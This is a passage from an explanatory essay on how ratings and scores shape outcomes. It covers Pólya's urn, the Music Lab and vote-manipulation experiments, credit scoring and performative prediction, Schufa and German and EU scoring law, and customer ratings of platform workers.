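The share of red balls jumps around at first but eventually settles, partly because each new ball matters less than the one before. With 1,000 balls in the urn, another ball changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The average change is also zero, so the changes largely cancel out instead of adding up. With 60 red balls and 40 blue, for example, the red share has a 60% chance of rising to 60.4% and a 40% chance of falling to 59.4%, which averages out at 60%.

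The red share can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, because nothing pulls it towards a particular value. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After 98 draws the urn contains 100 balls, and every number of reds from 1 to 99 is equally likely, so a red share of 5% is as likely as one of 50%.

If the colours represent two products, each draw represents a customer who copies a randomly chosen earlier customer. The urn model leaves out quality, however, and real customers can often tell whether they like what they get.

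### Running the same market eight times

We cannot tell from sales figures whether a hit song owes its success to luck, because they record only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, therefore created several histories. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom they recruited through a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

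The site assigned some participants at random to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others each entered one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants there had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The independent group's downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence.

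Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in random order. In experiment 2, the worlds listed them from most to least downloaded. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that a participant in one of the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the current favourite in experiment 1 and almost a 50% chance in experiment 2.

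The Gini coefficient measures how unequally downloads are spread across songs. It is 0 if every song has the same share and approaches 1 if a single song has them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in experiment 1 and from 0.45 to 0.56 in experiment 2, but was 0.19 in experiment 2's independent group. Popularity counts therefore made success more unequal, and sorting by popularity seems to have added to the effect.

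Unpredictability was the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. For a song with 10% of downloads in one world and 4% in another, the difference would be 6 percentage points. Success was less predictable in the worlds than in random halves of the independent group, and about 50% less predictable in experiment 2 than in experiment 1. The difference between the experiments narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The experiments also ran one after the other with different people (36% women in experiment 1 and 74% in experiment 2), so the list may not explain the whole change. But the songs' average ranks were very similar in both experiments, which suggests that the two groups had similar tastes.

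Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and Watts repeated experiment 2 with 2,930 mostly older and more international participants and found similar inequality, but unpredictability seemed lower. They suspect this is because participants in these worlds listened to about seven songs each instead of three or four, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

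### A single vote

Unlike Music Lab, *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of tampering with an individual item's score. The experiment took place on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. It lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers randomly gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone.

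A false up-vote from the researchers made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out. Taylor, one of the researchers, adds in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the false votes made people more likely to vote at all, but did not seem to attract especially positive or negative voters. At least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

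If users correct unfair criticism but not unfair praise, scores will drift upwards even without the kindness and fear that inflated ratings in the online labour market. But this asymmetry may not hold everywhere. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested to MIT News that it could reflect a generally positive mood on this site. The upward herding appeared for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics or IT.

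Aral warned that marketers and political operatives could exploit the effect. Bots make this easier, and people may follow them too. The 2025 study *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* reports that people still herd when they interact with bots. These findings are about people, so AI agents that rate products themselves might herd more or less.

### Does early success last?

Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, describes experiments in which Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil gave randomly chosen people or projects an early success. They ran the experiments on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. On Kickstarter, they donated to some projects that had no donations yet. Gaskell, in *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*, reports that 70% of these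 projects went on to attract other donors, compared with 39% of those they did not help.

Early donations after the first helped much less. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that Kickstarter projects given four donations later received 8.16 times as many donations as those given none, but only 1.91 times as many as those given one. The first donation therefore multiplied later donations by about 4.3, while the next three together less than doubled them. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, a colour that starts with four balls gets, on average, four times as many later draws as one that starts with a single ball. On Epinions, reviews given four positive ratings did no better than those given one. The Kickstarter donations also had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal.

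The results for petitions were weaker. The 2014 study found no significant effect of added signatures on the rate of signing across 200 petitions. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues tried again with 400 nearly identical petitions and a wider range of added signatures. More added signatures led to more real ones, but the effect was small, according to the abstract of their paper, *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*.

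Van de Rijt (2019) explains when an undeserved lead will last. Suppose that 15% of people would choose option A over option B if they knew nothing about its popularity, but 95% of the first choosers happen to pick A. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of them will choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. A's overall share then falls, so the crowd favours A less strongly and still fewer people choose it. A keeps its lead only if later people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. This condition always holds in Pólya's urn, where the chance of drawing red equals the share of red balls.

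Salganik and Watts tested this in a later Music Lab experiment, which van de Rijt reanalysed, by secretly reversing the rankings in two worlds after an initial period. The most popular song got the download count of the least popular and moved to the bottom of the list, the second most popular swapped with the second least popular, and so on. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the song moved down was the better one according to the independent group. All 20 of these songs gained ground in both worlds on the songs they had been swapped with. Among the later participants, the song that was originally most popular beat the one that had replaced it by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the rankings had fully recovered.

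Van de Rijt also compared the first and second halves of the original Music Lab downloads. In 15 of the 16 worlds, songs' popularity ranks matched their appeal more closely in the second half, when the match was nearly as close as the size of the worlds allowed. Van de Rijt looked at the order of the songs, while Salganik and colleagues looked at the size of the songs' market shares. The two findings are compatible because social influence can give the best song far too large a share without putting a worse song ahead of it.

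Van de Rijt then tested how such a process ends by asking 5,068 people to choose between two options on each of seven questions, on topics such as wallpaper, music and environmental ideas. Most participants saw false counts showing that about 93% of earlier participants had picked the less appealing option. The first 100 people chose that option about half the time, but by the end the more appealing option led on all seven questions.

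### When popularity decides what people see

In all of these experiments, people could still find the unpopular options. To test what happens when they cannot, Van de Rijt ran another version of his experiment in which the software picked two earlier participants at random and offered only the options they had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the software automatically recorded that choice for the new participant.

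Let s be the share of earlier choices that went to the worse option, A, and let p be the probability that a person who can choose between A and B picks A. The next recorded choice is A if both earlier choosers picked A, or if they differed and the new person picks A. Its probability is therefore

s² + 2s(1−s)p.

The chance that the next person chooses A exceeds A's current share, s, only if p, the probability that someone choosing between A and B picks A, is more than half. If p is exactly half, the process behaves like Pólya's urn. When A starts with 93% of choices, only about 13% of steps (2 × 0.93 × 0.07) give anyone a choice between A and B. If 40% of people given that choice would pick A, B gets 8.3% of the next choices, little more than its existing share of 7%.

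On two of the seven questions, 54% and 55% of participants picked A, and it kept its lead permanently. These figures come from only about 550 people, so the 54% could easily have been a little under half in another sample. But even where people preferred B, recovery was bound to be slow. Cristianini and Scantamburlo's fear is therefore most plausible where scores control opportunities, not just impressions. A worker whose early ratings are poor may get too few jobs to show that those ratings were unfair, and a feed that ranks posts by engagement can keep people from seeing a good post.

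Research funding works similarly, since a grant gives a scientist the means to win the next one. The 2025 article *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study in which applicants who narrowly won a competition later gathered more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers stopped applying. But the gap does not always last. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared narrow winners and losers at the US National Institutes of Health and found that the losers received $0.29 million less per person from the agency over the first five years, with no significant difference over the next five.

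### What designers can do

A site can hide an item's score until enough people have judged it independently. Early users must then search without guidance, and a short delay may achieve little. In Music Lab's experiment 2, Salganik and Watts found that people who saw no counts listened to 3.9 songs each and downloaded 38% of what they heard. A hundred such people would download each of the 48 songs about three times on average, so two equally good songs would often differ by two downloads through luck alone. A longer delay would make the counts more reliable but leave more people without them. Van de Rijt suggests that early Music Lab participants missed the best songs because they had no counts to guide them, while later participants used the counts to find better ones.

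Another option is to show users some unpopular or new items at random. Suppose that well-known items satisfy 80% of users and untried ones satisfy 50%. Giving one view in ten to untried items lowers overall satisfaction from 80% to 77%, but creates a chance of discovering something better. The users who get the bad items are worse off, which matters more when they are choosing a surgeon than when they are choosing a song.

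Choosing at random can sacrifice less quality if someone screens the candidates first. Between 2013 and 2021, the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, chose some projects by jury and others by lottery from proposals that had already passed a scientific check. According to the 2026 article *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, the two groups did not differ in standard measures such as publications and patent applications. The lottery winners were also more diverse, with more women and early-career researchers. Publications and patents are, however, imperfect proxies for good science.

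Operators can also let old ratings expire, so that a bad start does not hurt a seller's score forever. This helps only if newer ratings reflect quality. If someone removed the oldest ball from Pólya's urn after each draw, the share of red would wander until one colour disappeared. Expiry also makes scores noisier. If a seller satisfies 90% of buyers and all of them leave ratings, a percentage based on the last 400 ratings would typically be off by 1.5 points. With only the last 25, it would typically be off by 6, enough to move an honest seller up and down the rankings by chance. A dishonest seller would also need only 25 good sales to erase a bad record.

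## Credit scores and people who respond to the formula

Credit records expire too, but slowly. In the United States, a missed payment usually stays on a person's credit report for seven years, and while it is there it can make a loan more expensive or prevent them from renting a flat. People therefore try to find out what lowers their score and avoid it. Lenders update their formulas with data from borrowers who have already adapted to the old ones.

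### From loan decisions to flats and jobs

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to repay. To build one, a company searches the records of past borrowers for facts that distinguish those who failed to repay from those who repaid. Each fact adds or subtracts points according to how well it predicts repayment, and an applicant's points add up to the score. Suppose 20 extra points double the odds of repayment, and people with 600 points repay at odds of 10 to 1. Then people with 620 repay at 20 to 1 and people with 640 at 40 to 1, so the share who default falls from about 9% to 5% to 2%.

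The best-known American credit score comes from the company FICO, which introduced its general-purpose version in 1989. Cristianini and Scantamburlo give the weights of its three largest components, and two smaller ones make up the remaining 20%.

| Component | Weight | A way to raise it without becoming a safer borrower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 35% | Join a relative's well-kept card account |
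| Amounts owed, including the share of available credit in use | 30% | Open another card to raise the total limit |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Keep an old card that one no longer needs |
| New credit | 10% | Delay an application until after a more important one |
| Mix of credit types | 10% | Take out a small loan of a new type |

For example, someone who owes $3,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit is using 30% of their available credit. A second card with a $5,000 limit brings this down to 20%, although the debt is the same. Opening the new card may lose them a few points elsewhere in the formula, so it does not always raise their score.

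Lenders adopted scores to speed up their decisions, but Cristianini and Scantamburlo note that employers, landlords and utility companies now ask for credit checks too. In Germany, most people get their credit report from Schufa, a private company that collects data from more than 10,000 businesses. Schufa holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, people need an up-to-date report to rent a home, open a bank account, take out a loan or buy a car on finance.

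That last figure comes from vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations on complaints that its advice centres received between March and May 2026. Some people felt they had to consider their score before switching providers or signing a contract. One complained of losing points for regularly moving to cheaper offers. Another asked whether living on credit for longer was supposed to be better. The advice centres recorded these cases because they were striking, so they do not show how common such complaints are. A cheaper electricity contract makes it easier to pay one's bills, so a formula that discourages people from switching can make them less able to pay, which is the behaviour it is meant to predict.

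### Refitting a model to borrowers who have adapted

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts because people respond to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges an applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true. Borrowers can also respond by changing their records, as in the table above. In both cases, the lender's model affects the data it collects next.

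Lenders usually respond by refitting the model to the new data, and borrowers then adjust again. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this process settles down. They call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that results from its own use, so that refitting would not change it.

Sometimes no stable model exists. In a lending version of one of their examples, everyone repays if the lender predicts a default risk of at least 50%, perhaps because the warning frightens them, and everyone defaults if it predicts less. A lender that predicts 100% sees no defaults, so it refits and predicts 0%. Everyone then defaults, so it goes back to 100%. The model alternates forever because a tiny change in the prediction around 50% switches everyone between repaying and defaulting.

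Perdomo and colleagues rule out such jumps by limiting three quantities. Here, a model is a list of weights, and its loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. The lender tries to minimise the average loss.

- **Sensitivity, ε,** limits how strongly borrowers respond. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the points in one set to turn it into the other, using the shortest possible moves.
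- **Smoothness, β,** limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the data or the weights move by d, the slope changes by at most βd.
- **Strong convexity, γ,** is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. At a distance d from the best model, the slope is at least γd.

Suppose two models are a distance d apart and each is refitted to the data it produces. The two sets of data differ by at most εd, so at any given model the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd. The first loss has zero slope at its best fit, so the second loss has a slope of at most βεd there. That slope must also be at least γ times the distance to the second loss's best fit. The two refitted models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original ones.

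If one of the two models is the stable one, refitting leaves it unchanged and moves the other closer to it whenever εβ/γ is below 1, or equivalently, whenever ε is below γ/β. For example, with ε = 0.25, β = 4 and γ = 2, εβ/γ is 0.5, so the gap at least halves in every round. The table shows the largest gap the theorem allows, starting from 16.

| Ratio εβ/γ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
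| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 19.2 | 23.0 | 27.6 | 33.2 |

When the ratio is above 1, the theorem no longer guarantees that the model will settle, though it still may. Perdomo and colleagues show that the condition cannot be loosened in general, because for any β and γ there is a case with ε at or above γ/β in which refitting never settles. A lender can increase γ by adding a penalty for large weights. The model is then steadier but fits the data less closely.

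They then simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records, 45% of them from people who had defaulted. Simulated borrowers could change three of the ten features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. The borrowers weighed a lower predicted risk against the effort of changing their records, and their best choice was to shift each of these features by ε times its weight in the model. With ε at 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, for example, a feature shifts by 0.05 standard deviations. The changes did not affect whether borrowers repaid, so they were all gaming.

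The model settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when ε was large. In a version with only two features, the model swung back and forth. The theorem turned out to be cautious, since its guarantee covers only ε below about 0.02 with the values in the simulation. Perdomo and colleagues also tested a lender that adjusts its model in small steps, for which the theory sets a stricter limit. None of those runs met the limit, yet the model still settled when ε was small.

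The simulation used real credit records but hypothetical borrower responses, so it does not measure ε for actual borrowers. It also shifts everyone by the same amount, so no borrower overtakes another. Real borrowers differ in how much they know about the formula and how easily they can change their records.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) loosens the condition, showing that refitting settles for a broader class of problems if the lender also uses data from earlier rounds. This can help when a lender overcorrects. Suppose each refit lands on the other side of the stable model and 20% further away. A weight that starts 10 too high is then 12 too low, then 14.4 too high. If each new fit gives equal weight to the last two rounds of data, the errors become 10, −12, 1.2, 6.5, −4.6 and −1.1, and they gradually shrink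 towards zero. If the errors instead grew by 20% in the same direction each time, averaging two rounds would only slow the growth to about 13% a round.

Borrowers also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Schufa says its previous scores dated from 2016, and that small loans and comparison sites had since become more common. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the ratio shrinks when the model causes only part of the change. If the model causes half the change, the ratio halves, and ε can be twice as large before the guarantee fails. But the stable model then moves as the economy changes, so the lender has to keep updating its own model to match.

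### Accurate predictions can still be bad for borrowers

A stable model need not be the best one, even for the lender. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe a lender with two equally large groups of borrowers. If the lender treats everyone alike, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group default. (Real default rates are much lower.) Suppose a group's actual default rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the lender's prediction for that group is above 50%, and falls at the same rate when the prediction is below 50%.

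| Model | Predicted defaults, riskier group | Actual defaults, riskier group | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fit, to data from equal treatment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Model with the smallest error | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts both groups' default rates correctly, but the lender can reduce its error further by overstating the riskier group's risk. More people in that group then default, which makes each person's outcome easier to predict. This reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

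Each model in the table is worse for the riskier group than the one before. The safer group benefits by the same amount, so the total number of defaults stays the same while the gap between the groups widens. A lender that cared about profit instead of prediction error might choose yet another model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that when borrowers respond only weakly, every stable model is close to the one with the smallest prediction error. This should reassure lenders more than borrowers, because prediction error does not include the harm from a high interest rate. Refitting a stable model cannot reveal that harm either, because the data will keep confirming the model's predictions, including those it helped to make true.

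### Should borrowers know the formula?

A credit formula, like eBay's effective score for sellers, is harder to game if it is secret. But borrowers may then not know how to improve their score, or may not notice when it is wrong. Secrecy also does not stop them from responding to the formula, since they can act on rumours or pay someone for advice.

Disclosing the formula is less risky when honest effort is the easiest way to get a high score. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied when this is possible in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019). In their model, a person divides effort among several activities, some of which the designer wants to encourage, and the designer sees only the features that these activities produce.

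Suppose an hour of careful budgeting improves a borrower's payment record by 3 points and their use of credit by 3 points. An hour spent on one trick improves only the payment record, by 5 points, and an hour spent on another improves only the use of credit, by 5 points. If the formula counts only the use of credit, the second trick raises the score by 5 points an hour and budgeting raises it by 3. If the formula counts both equally, budgeting raises the score by 6 points an hour and either trick raises it by 5. The lender can publish that second formula, and people who want a high score will budget.

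This stops working if the tricks become more effective. At 7 points an hour, they beat budgeting whatever weights the lender chooses, because one of the two features must carry at least half of the total weight. Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition depends on whether the tricks can match the gains from an hour of budgeting in less than an hour. They take 1.2 hours in the first case (3/5 + 3/5) but only about 51 minutes in the second (3/7 + 3/7). Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any formula that rewards better features can encourage a given mix of activities, some weighted sum can too. A more complicated formula therefore does not help with this problem, but a new feature that is hard to fake might.

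The result depends on the designer knowing how each activity affects the features, and on people having the time and money to budget. Someone who misses payments because their wages arrive late may have no honest way to raise their score.

Lenders can counter gaming by requiring higher scores, but this also burdens applicants who already deserved a loan. Smitha Milli and colleagues called this the "social burden" in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019). Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 600, and anyone can inflate their score by up to 40 points at some expense. With a cutoff of 600, people with true scores as low as 560 can get loans. Raising the cutoff to 640 lets the lender approve exactly the people it wanted, but an applicant with a true score of 610 then has to inflate their score by 30 points to get a loan.

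The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to change their records. If some applicants can raise their scores by only 20 points, those with true scores between 600 and 619 will be refused even though they qualify. Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, a lender that gains accuracy by defending against gaming always increases the burden on qualified applicants. In a case study using American credit scores, the burden fell more heavily on Black applicants than on white ones.

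Keeping the formula secret might avoid some of this burden, but only if it prevents gaming. It also burdens applicants, because those who do not know what counts cannot make easy, honest improvements, such as correcting an old error in their record.

### When more lending does harm

Lenders approve some groups less often than others, and one remedy is to require equal approval rates. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu and colleagues, examines what happens to borrowers afterwards. In its model, a borrower's score rises if they repay and falls by more if they default. Lending to someone who is likely to default can therefore leave them with a lower score than refusing them would.

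Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 40 have a 70% chance and 40 have a 50% chance.

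| People approved | Average change in score across the group |
| --- | --- |
| The 20 safest | +10.5 |
| The 60 safest | +13.5 |
| All 100 | −1.5 |

A lender free to maximise profit would approve only the first 20. A rule that makes it approve 60 helps the group, although the lender loses money on the additional loans. But if the lender approves everyone in a much larger, safer group, it may prefer to approve all 100 in this group too, because it would lose more by turning away good customers in the larger one. The disadvantaged group's average score then falls.

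Liu and colleagues prove that equal approval rates can help a disadvantaged group, harm it or leave it largely unchanged. The same is true of a rule that requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay, and neither rule is always better than the other. They also find that fairness rules do better when the lender underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, because the additional loans then go to people who are safer borrowers than the lender thinks.

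A borrower's score can fall without their welfare falling, because someone who defaults has still had the use of the money, perhaps for something urgent. The model also covers only one round of lending. Even so, judging whether a rule has helped requires tracking what happens to borrowers as well as counting approvals.

### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and entitles those people to meaningful information about the logic involved. But a gap in the law used to let both banks and credit agencies avoid explaining how the agency had calculated a person's score. Blasek (2025) describes how the bank could say it knew only the score, and the agency could say it had made no decision.

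The EU Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about Schufa (C-634/21). It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else's decision, such as whether to grant a loan, depends decisively on the score (Heuking, 2026). Such scoring is forbidden unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies.

In February 2025, the same court ruled on what the explanation must contain (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court decided that the customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the agency used and how. Giving the customer a complex formula would not achieve this, and the agency did not have to describe every step of the calculation. It might be enough to tell people how different data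 would have changed their result. If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Telling people what would have changed their own result is a sensible compromise between publishing the formula and keeping it secret. A person can learn, for example, that having one fewer credit card would have changed the result, without seeing the other weights. But this gives limited protection against gaming, because if the score is a simple sum of points, a few hundred people could pool their explanations and work out most of the formula.

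German courts disagreed about how to apply the rulings. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a regional court judgment, required an agency to explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight. A narrower higher regional court ruling in January 2026, OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), held that creating a score or passing it on does not by itself give someone a claim.

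Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the dispute on 21 October 2026. The lawyer Clemens Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the case of a man who had asked Schufa about his scores in 2023. When the same bank enquired about him several times, Schufa put the probability that he would meet his obligations at between 2.13% and 22.43%. Its letter listed the types of data and marked each on a scale from "++" to "–", but did not explain why the probabilities differed.

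The court found that such a letter would not be an adequate explanation. Schufa would have to explain how it arrived at the marks, how it weighted the types of data and why the scores differed so much. But the man is entitled to this explanation only if a company relied heavily on the score in a decision that affected him. Schufa therefore formally won its appeal, and the case went back to the lower court.

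It is nearly impossible for a customer to prove what happened inside a bank, so the court reduced what claimants have to prove. They only need to show that Schufa sent a company a score and that the company, or one connected to it, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless Schufa casts doubt on this. Several higher regional courts had required more from claimants.

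The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), considers the rulings a dangerous precedent. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage would rather hear about a problem before being refused. However, taz's *Schufa muss transparenter werden* (2026) points out that the rulings concern Schufa's old score and the old law, both of which have since changed.

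### What Schufa has changed

Schufa introduced a new score in March 2026 and plans to replace all its old scores by the end of 2028. The old system used more than 250 criteria to calculate separate scores for different industries. BIIA notes that the basic score Schufa showed to consumers was not the one businesses saw. Under the new system, consumers and businesses see the same score, between 100 and 999, and consumers can calculate it themselves by adding up the points for twelve criteria.

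The new formula also penalises at least one kind of prudent behaviour less. According to PwC Legal, people used to lose points for comparing offers from several providers. Schufa now counts enquiries made within 28 days as one, and counts an enquiry and the contract it leads to as a single event.

A public formula can still produce scores that surprise people. One man in vzbv's report had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but a score of only 695. Schufa calculates scores from the information it stores, such as contracts and missed payments, and does not know how much money people have. Others said that their rating fell when the new system replaced the old one, although their finances had not changed, and that Schufa answered specific questions with general remarks. Adding up the twelve numbers is easier than finding out why a criterion counts or whether the entry behind it is correct.

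On 20 November 2026, Germany also gained a new law on scoring, Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which parliament had passed as part of the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). It permits automated scoring under certain conditions. Anyone who produces scores must tell people on request:

- which of their data and which criteria went into the score;
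- how the most influential criteria and categories of criteria compare in weight;
- how much the particular score can tell a company about them;
- which scores the agency produced and who received them.

The text does not require a company to have refused the person first, which seems to meet Hubrig's objection. People can also contest a decision that relies on a score, give their own view and have a human decide. But the wording will probably lead to disputes. In October, the Federal Court of Justice found two phrases in the lower court's order against Schufa too vague, and Parliament had used both in the new law. One referred to the criteria that influence a score "most strongly", and the other to the score's "informative value".

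Section 37a also restricts what agencies may count. They may use an unpaid bill that no court has confirmed and the debtor has not acknowledged only under certain conditions, for example after two written reminders, a four-week wait and a warning, and only if the debtor has not disputed the bill. They may not use age, sex, names, addresses, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or especially sensitive data such as health records. All the data they do use must demonstrably help to predict the behaviour in question, and nobody may use the scores for other purposes. (The EU's ban on social scoring is separate.)

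The ban on address data should end the practice of marking people down for living among neighbours with bad credit. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that the ban allowed no exceptions. It is less clear whether the ban covers how long someone has lived at an address, one of the criteria that people complained about to vzbv.

The ban on using age has a similar weakness. According to Biallo (2026), Schufa says it does not use age anyway. But one of its criteria is the age of a person's oldest credit card, and a 22-year-old cannot have had a card for 15 years. Such a criterion may well predict defaults, and if it does, the law seems to allow it. Publishing the formula changes little for young people, because they can earn those points only by waiting.

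## Customer ratings of platform workers

Under Schufa's new formula, young people can earn some points only by waiting, whereas a ride-hailing driver's score can change after every trip. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* by Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch. Most early apps offered rides or food delivery, but others now sell cleaning, care work and translation.

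The software in these apps does much of what a supervisor used to do. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) quotes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which calls this algorithmic management and defines it as the use of software to fully or partly automate assigning, monitoring and evaluating tasks.

### From stars to job offers, pay and deactivation

Besides customers' star ratings, an app can record where the worker's phone is, how long each job takes and how often the worker turns jobs down.

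*Resilience through resistance*, a paper on how workers cope with algorithmic control, notes that highly rated workers can get more access to work. Deliveroo, a food delivery company, used attendance to decide which riders got better access to shifts. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that this system unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. The system used missed shifts as a proxy for unreliability but didn't account for why riders had missed them.

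On some platforms, the rating also sets the worker's pay. One North American home-services platform, discussed below, paid workers with lower average ratings a smaller share of the price of their later jobs.

The most severe consequence is deactivation. Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud and suspended them, for example when location data suggested an unnecessary detour or when a driver accepted trips apparently without intending to complete them. Drivers could also lose their accounts because of low ratings. Suppose an app averages a driver's last 100 ratings and deactivates anyone below 4.6, the threshold in the press account that Cristianini and Scantamburlo quoted. A driver on 4.65 falls to 4.61 if one passenger gives one star instead of five, and to 4.57 if two do. Many passengers would consider four stars a good rating, but a driver who receives only four-star ratings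 is far below the threshold.

### What customers, workers and operators want

The customer wants good service, the worker wants a decent living, and the operator wants a reliable supply of workers at low cost. These goals often agree, since a polite driver brings the customer back, which benefits all three. They conflict when good service requires the worker to give up something that the rating doesn't measure.

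Some drivers also risk their safety to protect their ratings, just as others put up with bad behaviour for fear of a retaliatory review. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries accepted rides they thought unsafe, because turning them down could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. This can happen without anyone at the operator intending it. The operator's data show a completed trip and perhaps five stars, with no sign that anything went wrong.

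Customers can exploit workers' fear of low ratings. *Resilience through resistance* mentions passengers who give low ratings maliciously, for instance to avoid paying for a trip. Workers also lose points for traffic and other delays they cannot control.

Mistakes are another source of conflict, because they cost the worker much more than the operator. Suppose a driver brings in €800 a week in fares and the operator keeps a quarter. If the operator wrongly deactivates the driver, the driver loses €600 a week before expenses. The operator loses at most €200, and nothing if other drivers take the trips. Those drivers then earn the €600, so total income may hardly change, but one person has lost a living. The operator has little financial reason to prevent such errors, though it has more when drivers are scarce.

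Such errors seem to be common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of these, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the share among all platform workers could be lower. *Resilience through resistance* cites an earlier survey in which 19% of taxi drivers and 15% of delivery workers on such platforms had been deactivated, but that survey did not show how many had deserved it.

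Many of these workers can hardly afford to lose a week's income. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the French minimum wage.

### Five stars or a thumb

Customers can rate unfairly without meaning to. In 2025, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles published a study in *Nature* of racial bias on a home-services platform they did not name. The sample included 100,759 completed jobs in the United States and Canada and 69,971 customer ratings, according to Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system*.

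The platform originally asked customers for a rating of one to five stars. It then switched, without announcement, to asking only whether they would use the worker again, with a thumbs up or thumbs down as the answer. The table combines figures from Franklin and from Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*, an account by DeCelles's business school.

| | White workers | Non-White workers | Gap |
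| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average under five stars | 4.79 | 4.72 | 0.07 stars |
| Ratings with all five stars | 86.9% | 83.4% | 3.5 points |
| Thumbs up after the change | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.5 points |

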